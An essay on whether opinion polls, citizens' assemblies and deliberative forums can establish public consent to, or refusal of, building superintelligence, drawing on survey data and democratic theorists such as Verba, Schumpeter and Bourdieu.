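The organizers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses in French-speaking Switzerland, and 734 people answered a survey. Of these, 177 were willing to give up two weekends. The organizers drew 40 of these volunteers at random, adjusting each one's chances so that the group would resemble the region in age, sex, education and politics. This corrected some imbalances, such as the share with a university education, which fell from 49% of the volunteers to 38% of the final group. It could not correct for interest in the subject,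 and only 2.5% of those contacted had volunteered.

In the survey, 37% felt positive about AI's effect on society, 31% felt negative and 30% were neutral. But 70% wanted the authorities to strictly control AI's development, and 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable.

On the first weekend, the assembly heard from experts and politicians and drew up eight groups of issues. On the second, it reduced these to five and wrote 20 proposals, voting where members disagreed. The proposals include a new federal office for AI, a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for human-made work, an independent body to audit AI, and a federal task force on cybercrime.

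None of the 20 proposals would pause or ban superintelligence. The closest is a general message in the report's preamble, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master", in which the members say they don't support AI making decisions in their place and call for limits on its ability to decide autonomously. That could apply equally to a superintelligence or to software that rejects loan applications.

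Oddly, loss of control didn't become one of the five issues, although slightly more people in the survey were highly concerned about it than about job losses, which did become one. Members may have decided after discussion that it was less urgent, or that Switzerland could do little about it. They may also have heard little about it, since the opening lecture covered the history of AI, how it works, the resources it needs, open models and Swiss projects.

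The lecturer, Marcel Salathé, came from the EPFL AI Center, which organized and partly paid for the assembly. He spoke again on the second day. By the end, members were on average more favorable to AI, and they proposed, among other things, lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL as the first example. Nothing suggests that Salathé misled anyone, and members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But people who have just learned about a subject from one friendly expert will find it hard to notice anything the expert left out.

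### No group has deliberated about a ban

No deliberative poll, citizens' assembly or survey of people briefed on the arguments appears to have covered whether to pause or ban superintelligence. Such exercises have so far mostly been about how AI should behave once it exists. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* covers a forum that consulted 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States about chatbots, including how human a chatbot should seem and which sources it should use. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Participants were more open to high-stakes uses if safeguards came with them, according to Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute.

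Part of the reason is surely who organizes these forums. Meta commissioned the one on chatbots. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* lists other efforts by AI companies. In 2023 Anthropic helped collect principles for a chatbot from about 1,000 Americans, and OpenAI funded ten teams to try out ways of gathering public input. A company that has decided to build more powerful AI has an obvious interest in learning how customers want the AI to behave, and much less interest in asking whether to build it.

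In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, call for a worldwide citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, to help set the speed of AI development. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to include such assemblies in international negotiations, was still designing them in September 2026.

It is hard to predict what a deliberating group would say about a ban on superintelligence. The Swiss members became more favorable to AI, but superintelligence was not on their agenda. The Maryland respondents supported a ban on autonomous weapons after reading the arguments against one, but most people already find such weapons frightening. Members of an assembly on superintelligence would hear much more than poll respondents do about its possible benefits and about how little anyone knows about controlling it.

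Conversations with chatbots might be a faster substitute for deliberative polls. Hewitt and colleagues had Americans discuss proposals from earlier deliberative polls with one of six chatbots, for about ten minutes on average. Average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls. The polls had also brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, but the chatbot conversations did not. Landemore suggests starting with a worldwide consultation through the companies' own AI models because she thinks nothing else is fast enough, though she accepts that the result would have limited legitimacy. That seems tolerable for finding out what people hope to use AI for. It seems less tolerable for deciding whether to build superintelligence, because the companies that want to build it would supply the chatbots.

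### Briefings, small samples and divided experts

Participants know little at the start, so whoever writes the briefing strongly influences their final opinions. Superintelligence makes this problem worse, because the briefing has to address how likely a catastrophe is and no neutral figure exists. Having experts from both sides check the text helps, but the organizers still choose the experts.

A better safeguard would be to have supporters and opponents of a ban each write a briefing, then assign the two briefings to discussion groups at random. If the groups reached similar conclusions, the choice of briefing could not explain them. If they didn't, the organizers could see how much the briefing had influenced the result. Letting participants call their own witnesses would also help.

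Random selection matters as much as the briefing. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a five-week inquiry by members of the campaign group Project Save the World, who volunteered and studied before each discussion. They may have learned as much as the members of any assembly, but people who join such a group probably worry more than most about global dangers, so their conclusions can't represent the public's.

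Deliberation is meant to teach the members of a random sample things that the rest of the public doesn't know, so their conclusions afterwards no longer represent what the public thinks. If 523 people changed their minds at the event in Dallas, that left the views of more than 200 million other American adults unchanged. A government that followed the 523 against a majority of voters would need further justification, and voters who had never heard of the event could reasonably resent the decision.

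Ireland has dealt with this by combining assemblies with referendums. In 2017 a citizens' assembly recommended removing the near-total ban on abortion from the constitution, and in 2018 voters did so. The assembly informed the public debate, but voters made the decision. Landemore wants something similar for AI, with governments committing in advance to act on the results. Without that commitment, participants in a deliberative poll give their opinions but don't authorize anything.

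Informed people disagree about superintelligence, though critics of uninformed majorities sometimes write as if they agreed. Bryson (2026), an AI ethics scholar, asks governments for "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat" in *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, by contrast, signed the Statement on Superintelligence. A well-briefed citizen will learn that the experts disagree but may still not know which of them is right.

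This slightly weakens the case for deliberation, but it weakens the case for leaving the matter to experts much more. Courts already ask ordinary people to decide between opposing experts. Jurors can't repeat the scientific work, but they can hear each side question the other, and legal rules determine what they must do if they remain unsure, which in a criminal trial is to acquit.

### What needs expertise and what does not

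Jurors must acquit if they have a reasonable doubt. That rule comes from a judgment that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, not from forensic science. Decisions about superintelligence also combine technical questions with value judgments.

Suppose p is the chance that building superintelligence would cause a catastrophe, and r is the highest chance of catastrophe that people would accept in return for the benefits. On this simple account, development should go ahead only if p is no greater than r. Estimating p requires technical knowledge, but technical knowledge can't determine r, which depends on how people weigh a cure for cancer or a longer life against the survival of everyone they know.

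Separating how much risk the public would accept from how much risk experts estimate shows when disagreement among experts matters. If the public would accept a risk of 1 in 1,000, and experts' estimates range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5, every estimate exceeds that limit. The disagreement matters only if some experts put the risk below 1 in 1,000, as those who dismiss the danger presumably do. Somebody then has to decide who bears the burden of proof, which is a value judgment, as is deciding how much risk to accept.

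Pollsters have already asked, in effect, whether developers should bear the burden of proof. About a third of respondents in the 2025 Future of Life Institute survey wanted proof of safety before anyone builds superhuman AI, a view people can hold without understanding machine learning.

Respondents would need to know much more to judge a particular law. Whether inspectors could find a secret project, or whether a legal definition would cover ordinary chatbots, is mostly a technical question. A poll that asks people to approve a detailed bill mixes such questions with value judgments, and the resulting percentage can't show which of these respondents were answering.

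Xiyue (2026) proposes a similar division of work in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*. Assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted properly. They are poorly suited to finding out why an AI system failed, which takes speed and specialized skill and may involve information that is dangerous to share. For emergencies, Xiyue suggests that an assembly set limits in advance and that officials act quickly within them.

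AI companies currently both measure the risks of their systems and decide how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but Landemore and Tang point out that these evaluators would judge the systems against risk thresholds the companies themselves define. Although the evaluators have the expertise to measure a risk, the companies have no special qualification for deciding how much of it everyone else should bear.

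How much risk people will accept depends partly on facts, such as how large the benefits would be and whether another country would build superintelligence anyway. People also struggle to think about small probabilities, so an assembly would need help understanding what 1 in 1,000 means, perhaps by comparison with the risks of surgery or flying.

Nobody has ever built a superintelligence, so however long the public deliberates, experts can offer it only their judgment of the risk. A surgeon, by contrast, can tell a patient how often an operation goes wrong because other surgeons have performed it thousands of times. But a patient could still make an informed decision about an untried operation if the surgeon told her it was untried.

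## Whether a polled majority can refuse or consent for the public

A patient who agrees to an untried operation takes the risk on herself alone. Superintelligence would put everyone at risk, so anyone who says the public has refused it has to get from what most respondents tell a pollster to what companies may do to the whole population. Campaigners rarely spell out that step. In full, the argument goes roughly like this:

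1. Most people object to companies building superintelligence now.
2. They have considered the matter enough for their objection to count.
3. They are the right public, meaning the people whose permission the companies need.
4. Nobody may legitimately impose a grave risk on people who object to it.
5. Therefore companies can't legitimately build superintelligence now.

The fourth premise could mean that nobody may impose a grave risk on any individual who objects. One objector would then be enough, whatever the majority thought, but this reading would also rule out almost all dams and chemical plants. The premise could instead mean that nobody may impose a grave risk on a *public* that objects. This is easier to accept, but it requires a rule for deciding when a public as a whole has objected, and not just many of its members. Elections and referendums have such a rule, which voters know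 in advance, but polls do not, so the argument needs the extra premise that a public objects whenever most of its members do.

### What the 2025 figures would authorize

In the 2025 Future of Life Institute survey, 64% of respondents said superhuman AI should either never be built or not be built until people can control it and make it safe. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) take this figure as evidence of broad support for a moratorium, and cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll as further support. (Two of them are affiliated with the institute, including its executive director, Anthony Aguirre.) But the 64% combines respondents whose answer would authorize a permanent ban with those whose answer would authorize a ban only until those conditions are met.

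Suppose that online survey of 2,000 Americans had been a binding referendum, where a proposal needs more than half of all votes to pass. The middle column below counts only respondents whose answers clearly fit the proposal. The last column adds the 16% whose answers were ambiguous and the 4% outside all the pollster's groups.

| Proposal | Clear support | With every unclear answer added |
|---|---|---|
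| Go ahead now | 16% | 36% |
| Ban it permanently | 30% | 50% |
| Don't build it until people can control it and make it safe | 64% | 84% |

Support for going ahead now falls far short of a majority. Support for a permanent ban also falls short, since it would reach only half even if every unclear answer were counted in its favor. The halt has majority support, and it would also meet the 60% that Florida requires for amendments to its constitution, but not a two-thirds rule.

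The test assumes that people vote only for a position they chose in the survey, or for one their choice clearly implies. If the only alternative to a permanent ban were a race, some of the 34% who chose the conditional ban might vote for the permanent one. Responses to AIPI's June 2026 survey also shifted when it changed the alternative to a temporary ban.

The conditional ban also has the advantage of being the middle position. If the answers are ordered from strictest to most permissive, the first 30% of respondents say "never" and the next 34% want a conditional ban, so the median respondent is in the second group. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the middle position on such a scale beats every other position in a head-to-head vote, provided that everyone prefers positions closer to their own. Here the conditional ban would beat a permanent one by about 70 to 30 and going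 ahead by at least 64 to 36. But it wins only among the positions on this list. Voters polled by AIPI preferred mandatory safety standards to a temporary ban.

It is harder to say what the 34% have authorized for the future. A patient can consent conditionally by signing a form that lets the surgeon remove her appendix if it is inflamed. This works because the form specifies the operation and both know that the surgeon will judge whether the appendix is inflamed. The 34% wanted confirmation of safety and control, but the answer they chose left open who would provide it and how much risk could remain. A company that declared its own system safe could not claim that they had already agreed, nor could a campaigner count them as supporters of a ban that continued after convincing proof of safety. They come closest to supporting a halt that someone other than the developers can lift, after going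 back to the public with the evidence.

The first premise is therefore reasonably secure for Americans, as long as it keeps the word "now".

### Polls as an equal voice

The second premise, that people have considered the matter enough, depends partly on what polls are for. The first scientific pollsters had large ambitions for them. Igo (2006), in *A Gold Mine and a Tool for Democracy*, quotes from George Gallup and Saul Rae's 1940 book. Gallup and Rae believed polls would let Americans "speak for themselves" instead of through political machines and pressure groups, which Gallup described as "minorities representing themselves as the majority". They looked forward to a time when anyone could find out what the majority wanted at any moment. Their competitor Elmo Roper called polls "democracy's auxiliary ballot box".

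Igo, a historian, doubts that the early polls lived up to this. Newspapers and other corporations paid for them, and the pollsters' assumptions about women, workers, immigrants and Black Americans affected whom they counted as the public. Bowman writes in *Knowing the Public Mind* that Gallup and Rae themselves warned that polling would need a fresh evaluation once it had matured.

In *The Citizen as Respondent*, the political scientist Sidney Verba (1996) defended polls more carefully. Officials learn what people want mainly from those who write letters, give money and join organizations, all of which takes resources. In research by Verba and two colleagues, about 90% of people with advanced education and professional jobs said they planned meetings and gave presentations, compared with around 5% of high-school-educated workers in lower-status jobs. Pollsters seek people out, giving each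 an equal chance to take part and an equal voice. Wilson Quarterly's *Poll Power* takes up Verba's point and argues that surveys are especially valuable in the United States, where the rich are much more active in politics than the poor.

AI is a good example of what worried Verba. A company can hire lobbyists to argue that Congress should leave it alone. Congress is far more likely to learn of the worries of a truck driver like Ron Theusch from a poll than from him directly.

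Silence can also mean that someone doesn't much care. Verba thought officials may reasonably give such people less weight, because strongly held preferences should count for more. On abortion, for example, the Americans most opposed to it devoted 58% of their political activity to the issue, while those most in favor of abortion rights devoted 11%. He contrasted this with government benefits. People on welfare reported more serious needs than people on Social Security, but were only a third as likely to have been politically active about their program, because they lacked money and skills.

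Most people who worry about AI have been quiet about it. Many may not be very worried, since polls show that AI ranks low among voters' priorities. But some may have lacked a chance to act, since voters in Ohio towns did weigh in when data centers were on the ballot.

Verba wanted officials to have equal information about everyone, but he rejected government by survey because the pollster chooses the questions, wealthy interests can pay for more polls than poor ones, and many answers are poorly thought out. He thought people were much more reliable about their own needs and values than about the details of policy. His defense of surveys therefore shows that officials should listen to the majority on superintelligence, but it leaves open whether the majority has thought hard enough to be right, or has the authority to decide.

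### Doubts about a public will

Several theorists deny that there is any public will for a poll to find. The journalist Walter Lippmann argued in the 1920s that the public can't govern, because its members see every problem from the outside, arrive late and soon lose interest. They can't design or carry out a policy, only support or oppose the people who do, and Lippmann thought they used that power best when they restrained someone who was bound by no rule. On this view, the public could still refuse by turning against a company that was endangering it, but it could not write the rules for a new AI agency.

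The economist Joseph Schumpeter attacked the idea of a popular will in *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy*, a chapter of his 1942 book. He argued that no single common good exists for everyone to recognize, because people have different ultimate values. Even people who share the goal of health disagree about vaccination. The 34% who wanted superhuman AI to be safe first would probably disagree just as much about what counts as safe.

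Schumpeter also thought that people reason badly about national affairs because their mistakes have no immediate consequences for them. The ordinary citizen puts more disciplined effort into a game of bridge, where a mistake loses points at once, than into a political problem. Interest groups can then shape opinion much as advertisers do, and the result is largely "a manufactured will". Polling on California's SB 1047 is consistent with this view, since one-sided descriptions of the bill produced anything from 28% to 77% support.

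Schumpeter doubted people's judgment as citizens, except on matters they know at first hand and, to a lesser extent, local affairs. That exception fits the data center votes better than it fits polls on superintelligence. Defenders of the industry might also find support in Schumpeter, since he trusted people's judgment more as shoppers than as citizens. If he was right, their subscriptions should count for more than their poll answers. But his shoppers learn by buying the same things repeatedly, and he warned that the public can't easily experiment with many of its most important decisions. A subscriber can find out whether she likes a chatbot by using it for a month, but that teaches her little about superintelligence, which she can't try before deciding whether to accept it.

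The extra premise, that a public objects whenever most of its members do, looks weak on this account. In a passage reproduced in *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2023), Schumpeter wrote that the will of the majority is not the will of "the people", which is a "mosaic" that the majority's will fails to represent. This is hard to dispute as a description of public opinion. In the 2025 survey, one respondent in six was willing to see superhuman AI developed through normal business processes or faster, and a claim that "the public" objects leaves them out.

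But democracies can act without a common will if they have a procedure that people accept even when they lose. *Democracy Before, In, and After Schumpeter* (2017) accepts Schumpeter's criticism of the common will but suggests a wider view of democracy than his, which was purely about elections. The wider view includes the public's power to contest decisions. People can contest the same decision for different reasons. A worker who fears for her job, a Catholic who thinks only God should create minds and a programmer who expects a catastrophe can all refuse superintelligence even though they have no common plan.

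The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1973), in *Public Opinion Does Not Exist*, was mainly suspicious of the questions polls ask. He said every poll assumes that everybody can have an opinion, that all opinions have equal value, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking, and he doubted all three. He and his colleagues looked through French pollsters' files and found more than 200 questions about education since the protests of May 1968, but fewer than 20 from 1960 to 1963. Pollsters became interested when education became a problem for people in power, although schools had mattered to parents all along.

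Polls on superintelligence have a similar history. The Future of Life Institute published its survey with an open letter, and Data for Progress released its poll six days after the Sanders–Casar bill was announced. Respondents might have preferred to talk about something else, such as whether their employer may replace them, though that doesn't make their answers false. Bourdieu also objected to dropping people who don't reply. In AIPI's June 2026 survey, voters chose a ban over no regulation by 63% to 17%. A campaigner who left out everyone else could truthfully say that 79% of those with an opinion wanted the ban.

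Pollsters can also make it easy to admit ignorance. Bowman describes a Gallup poll from July 2001 in which 57% of Americans said they didn't know enough to say whether the government should fund embryonic stem-cell research. By contrast, 93% took a side on the Sanders–Casar bill within days, though superintelligence is surely no easier to understand than stem cells. A poll that let people say they didn't know enough would better test the second premise.

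Bourdieu argued that "mobilized" opinion, which organized groups have the power to press on a government, is the kind that really affects politics. In his view, an education minister acts on a call or visit from a university dean, not on a survey. Verba would have agreed about how ministers behave, but he wanted polls to reduce that inequality. If the government listened only to mobilized opinion on AI, it would hear from AI companies more than from most other groups.

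Christopher Achen argued in the 1970s that vague questions caused respondents' inconsistent answers, but he later became much more pessimistic about voters. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), he and Larry Bartels argued that most people choose a party because of their social identities and then adopt many of its policies as their own. If so, an opinion poll partly measures what party leaders have been saying. Something like this happened in the September 2024 poll on SB 1047, when support among Democrats fell after they read that Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill. The parties have not yet taken clear sides on superintelligence, so Achen and Bartels's objection has less force for now, but it implies that the majority could break up once the parties do.

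None of these theorists shows that respondents have no views at all. Their arguments are strongest against the idea that a poll reveals a public instruction to adopt a particular policy. The political scientist Robert Weissberg, whose work Bowman discusses, thinks policymakers should ignore polls on complicated policies, because respondents state their wishes without considering costs or risks. But he accepts polls as a guide to personal values, and how much danger people are willing to accept is closer to a value. The second premise is plausible if "their objection" means unwillingness to run the risk, and much less plausible if it means support for a particular ban.

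### Whether "no" needs less evidence than "yes"

Campaigners can rely on weaker evidence by arguing that consent is missing until people give it. The burden of proof then falls on anyone who claims to have consent, and those who deny it need only point out that nobody has produced any. On this view, a flawed poll can help show that consent is missing, but showing that it exists would require very strong evidence.

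The claim is right about surgery. When an unconscious patient needs urgent treatment, doctors may presume that she would consent. If her daughter then tells them that she had always refused such treatment, they can't simply keep presuming this, even though the daughter's report is hearsay. But no such report could replace the consent of a patient who is awake.

Defenders of the industry rely on something like presumed consent when they say that people would welcome superintelligence if they understood its benefits. Polls are accurate enough to undermine that presumption. For a majority to favor going ahead now, the 2025 survey would have to have understated support by more than 34 points. Even if everyone with an unclear answer supported development, the survey would still have to be off by more than 14 points. Few of the faults that critics find in polls would cause an error that large.

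If the figures were reversed and 64% had said that companies should go ahead, the same poll would be far too weak to prove consent, because those respondents would only have stated a preference. That preference would not give a company permission to build superintelligence, just as a patient who tells a friend that she isn't afraid of hospitals has not consented to surgery.

However, this asymmetry proves less than some campaigners want. Weak evidence can support the claim that the public has not consented, but not the stronger claim that the public has refused, which needs its own evidence.

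The asymmetry also applies only where people need permission to act. A baker doesn't need the public's consent to open a shop, even if a poll finds that most residents dislike the idea. Whether developers of superintelligence are more like the baker or the surgeon depends on the fourth premise.

Opponents of a ban can likewise argue that the public hasn't consented to one, and that only 30% chose a permanent ban. The Sanders–Casar bill could send people to prison, so the government would certainly need authority to impose it. Supporters can reply that a legislature has a recognized way to get that authority, by passing a law that voters can later make it repeal, while companies have no comparable way to get permission to endanger everyone. But the objection does show that a poll can't authorize a ban on its own, so the 64% gives nobody the right to shut down a laboratory until Congress acts.

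### Which public counts

Nearly all the surveys on superintelligence were of Americans, who are about 4% of the world's people. If a company lost control of a superintelligence, the other 96% would be in danger too, so the third premise looks false as stated.

Americans are also unusually gloomy about AI. In the 2026 survey of 32 countries behind Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, they were more likely than people in any other country to expect AI to harm their national economy. Most Americans called AI's effect on society today mixed, but 35% called it negative and only 10% positive. People in Canada, Australia and Great Britain were also more nervous and less excited about AI than most. Part of the difference in attitudes may come from how useful people have found AI, since 49% of American workers said it had saved them time, against an average of 62% across the 32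 countries. Opposition to superintelligence may well be weaker outside the United States too.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, provide the best comparison of what people in different countries want governments to do. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents compared pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, put either governments or technology companies in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features separately, so they could measure how much each one affected the choice. Making respondents choose between two proposals also limits acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey suggests.

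Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety, or about 56% to 44%. In many of the pairs both proposals must have had the same aim, which narrows the gap. If the researchers combined the features at random, the safety proposal won roughly 60% of the time when the aims differed. The 12-point gap was about four times as large as the gaps for who should be in charge and at what level.

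The countries differed in ways that matter for superintelligence:

| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or companies in charge | International or national rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
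| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| China | No clear preference | Government | National |

The seven countries contain more than two-fifths of the world's people, but Lundgren and Tallberg interviewed about 2,000 in each, so their combined result gives a South African far more weight than an Indian. The preference for safety was weakest in China and India, which have nearly four-fifths of the seven countries' combined population. Weighting everyone equally would therefore make the overall preference smaller than the headline result. The United States and China, the two countries most likely to build superintelligence, were also the only two whose people did not favor international rules.

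Respondents with high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs cared less about safety relative to innovation than other respondents did. They are also the people officials hear from most, if Verba was right. Lundgren and Tallberg, who didn't ask about superintelligence, conclude that current policies in several countries don't match what citizens want, and that the American approach is the worst match, even for Americans' own preferences.

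Supporters of the argument can still defend the third premise by saying that a national public is the right one to refuse a project within its borders, even though it is much too small to consent to a global danger. A tenant can refuse to let a builder through her apartment, but she can't permit him to demolish the whole building. In the same way, Americans have authority over companies in the United States and can stop them through American law without asking anyone abroad, but they can't accept the risk on behalf of Brazilians or Indians.

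People in other countries who hope for cures or cheaper goods might complain that Americans had decided for them. They would lose something, but American companies have no obvious duty to them to build superintelligence. Their complaint would be stronger if the United States tried to stop their own countries from building it, as the Sanders–Casar bill would.

If the public is widened to everyone at risk, it also includes people no pollster can interview, such as young children and future generations. No government has ever obtained the consent of everyone a technology might affect. If consent to superintelligence required everyone's agreement, it would be impossible, and the question would be which institutions may decide on other people's behalf.

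### Risks that nobody voted on

The strongest objection to the fourth premise is that governments constantly allow risks without asking the public. Americans never held a national vote on nuclear power or on cars, which kill roughly 40,000 of them a year. If a majority's objection were enough to make an activity illegitimate, the legitimacy of many ordinary activities would depend on the latest poll.

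Majorities have also objected to things that were none of their business. Bowman notes that in 1958 only 4% of white Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people. The majority's disapproval gave it no right to forbid these marriages, because they put nobody else in danger. An objection has force under the fourth premise only if the risk to the objector is real, and a poll can show only that people believe the risk is real.

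Evidence of the danger therefore must come from elsewhere. Roussel and colleagues use a 15% chance of catastrophe in their model of two countries racing to build superintelligence. They base it partly on a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers. Between 38% and 51% of those researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster as severe as permanent loss of human control. Such estimates are guesses by informed people, and many experts reject them. But a 10% chance of catastrophe would be grave by any normal standard.

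In their model, C is how bad a catastrophe would be, on a scale where building superintelligence safely is worth 1. A much simpler calculation in the same units shows how the highest acceptable risk depends on C. If p is the chance of catastrophe and not building is worth nothing, going ahead is worthwhile on average only if (1 − p) is greater than p × C, so the highest acceptable risk is 1/(1 + C). By this calculation, someone who accepts a 15% risk must think a catastrophe would be less than six times as bad as success would be good, and someone who thinks it would be 999 times as bad should accept a risk of no more than 1 in 1,000.

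The objection is right that a risk can be legitimate without a referendum, and even against the wishes of a majority, if an accountable body has allowed it and keeps the power to stop it. Nuclear power is an example. Congress passed a law in 1954 that let private companies own reactors, and federal regulators decide whether each one may operate. Voters who disliked the policy could elect people to change it. Congress has given no such permission to companies that want to build superintelligence.

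A defender of the industry could argue that Congress has decided by doing nothing, since its members know about the polls and people in a free country may do whatever the law doesn't forbid. This argument has some force, because it would be strange to require a special license for every new invention. But the presumption of freedom is weakest when one person's activity could kill others, and Congress can fail to agree on a law without accepting the danger. The harm from cars built up slowly enough for governments to add speed limits and seat belts. A government that lost control of a superintelligence might have no chance to add rules afterward.

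### What a ban would take from people who want the benefits

The 16% who would let development go ahead could object that a ban harms them too. Someone dying of a disease that superintelligence would cure has as much at stake as anybody who fears extinction. If the principle that nobody may impose a serious loss on people who object rules out building superintelligence, it seems to rule out a ban too.

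One answer is that stopping a danger is different from causing one. A dying patient may choose to take an untested drug, but she can't insist that her doctor put it in the town's water supply, even if that were the only way for her to get it. Similarly, a ban on superintelligence would leave her without a cure that she never had a right to obtain by risking other people's lives. This answer is fairly convincing for a short halt but less so for a permanent ban, under which people would go on dying of diseases that a safe system might have cured, long after the reason for the ban had gone. The survey is consistent with this distinction, since most respondents did not choose a permanent ban.

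The answer also assumes that a ban would remove the danger. Roussel and colleagues quote a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that the United States would "hand an enormous advantage to China" if it stopped alone. In the paper's model, that worry is justified when two countries are almost level and fear losing the race more than they fear a catastrophe, because both will keep going. If they fear a catastrophe enough, each does better by stopping, though in some cases only if it trusts the other to stop too. In the first situation, an American ban would impose losses on people who want the benefits and still leave everyone exposed to much of the risk.

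These objections narrow the fourth premise to the claim that private companies may not impose a grave and irreversible risk on a public that objects, unless an accountable government has considered the risk and allowed it. The narrower conclusion is that, if the risk is as grave as many researchers think, companies can't legitimately build superintelligence on their own authority. Congress could still authorize it within the United States even if most voters were against it, much as Newsom had the authority to veto SB 1047. Americans would then have to direct their objection at Congress, and people in other countries would still not have been asked.
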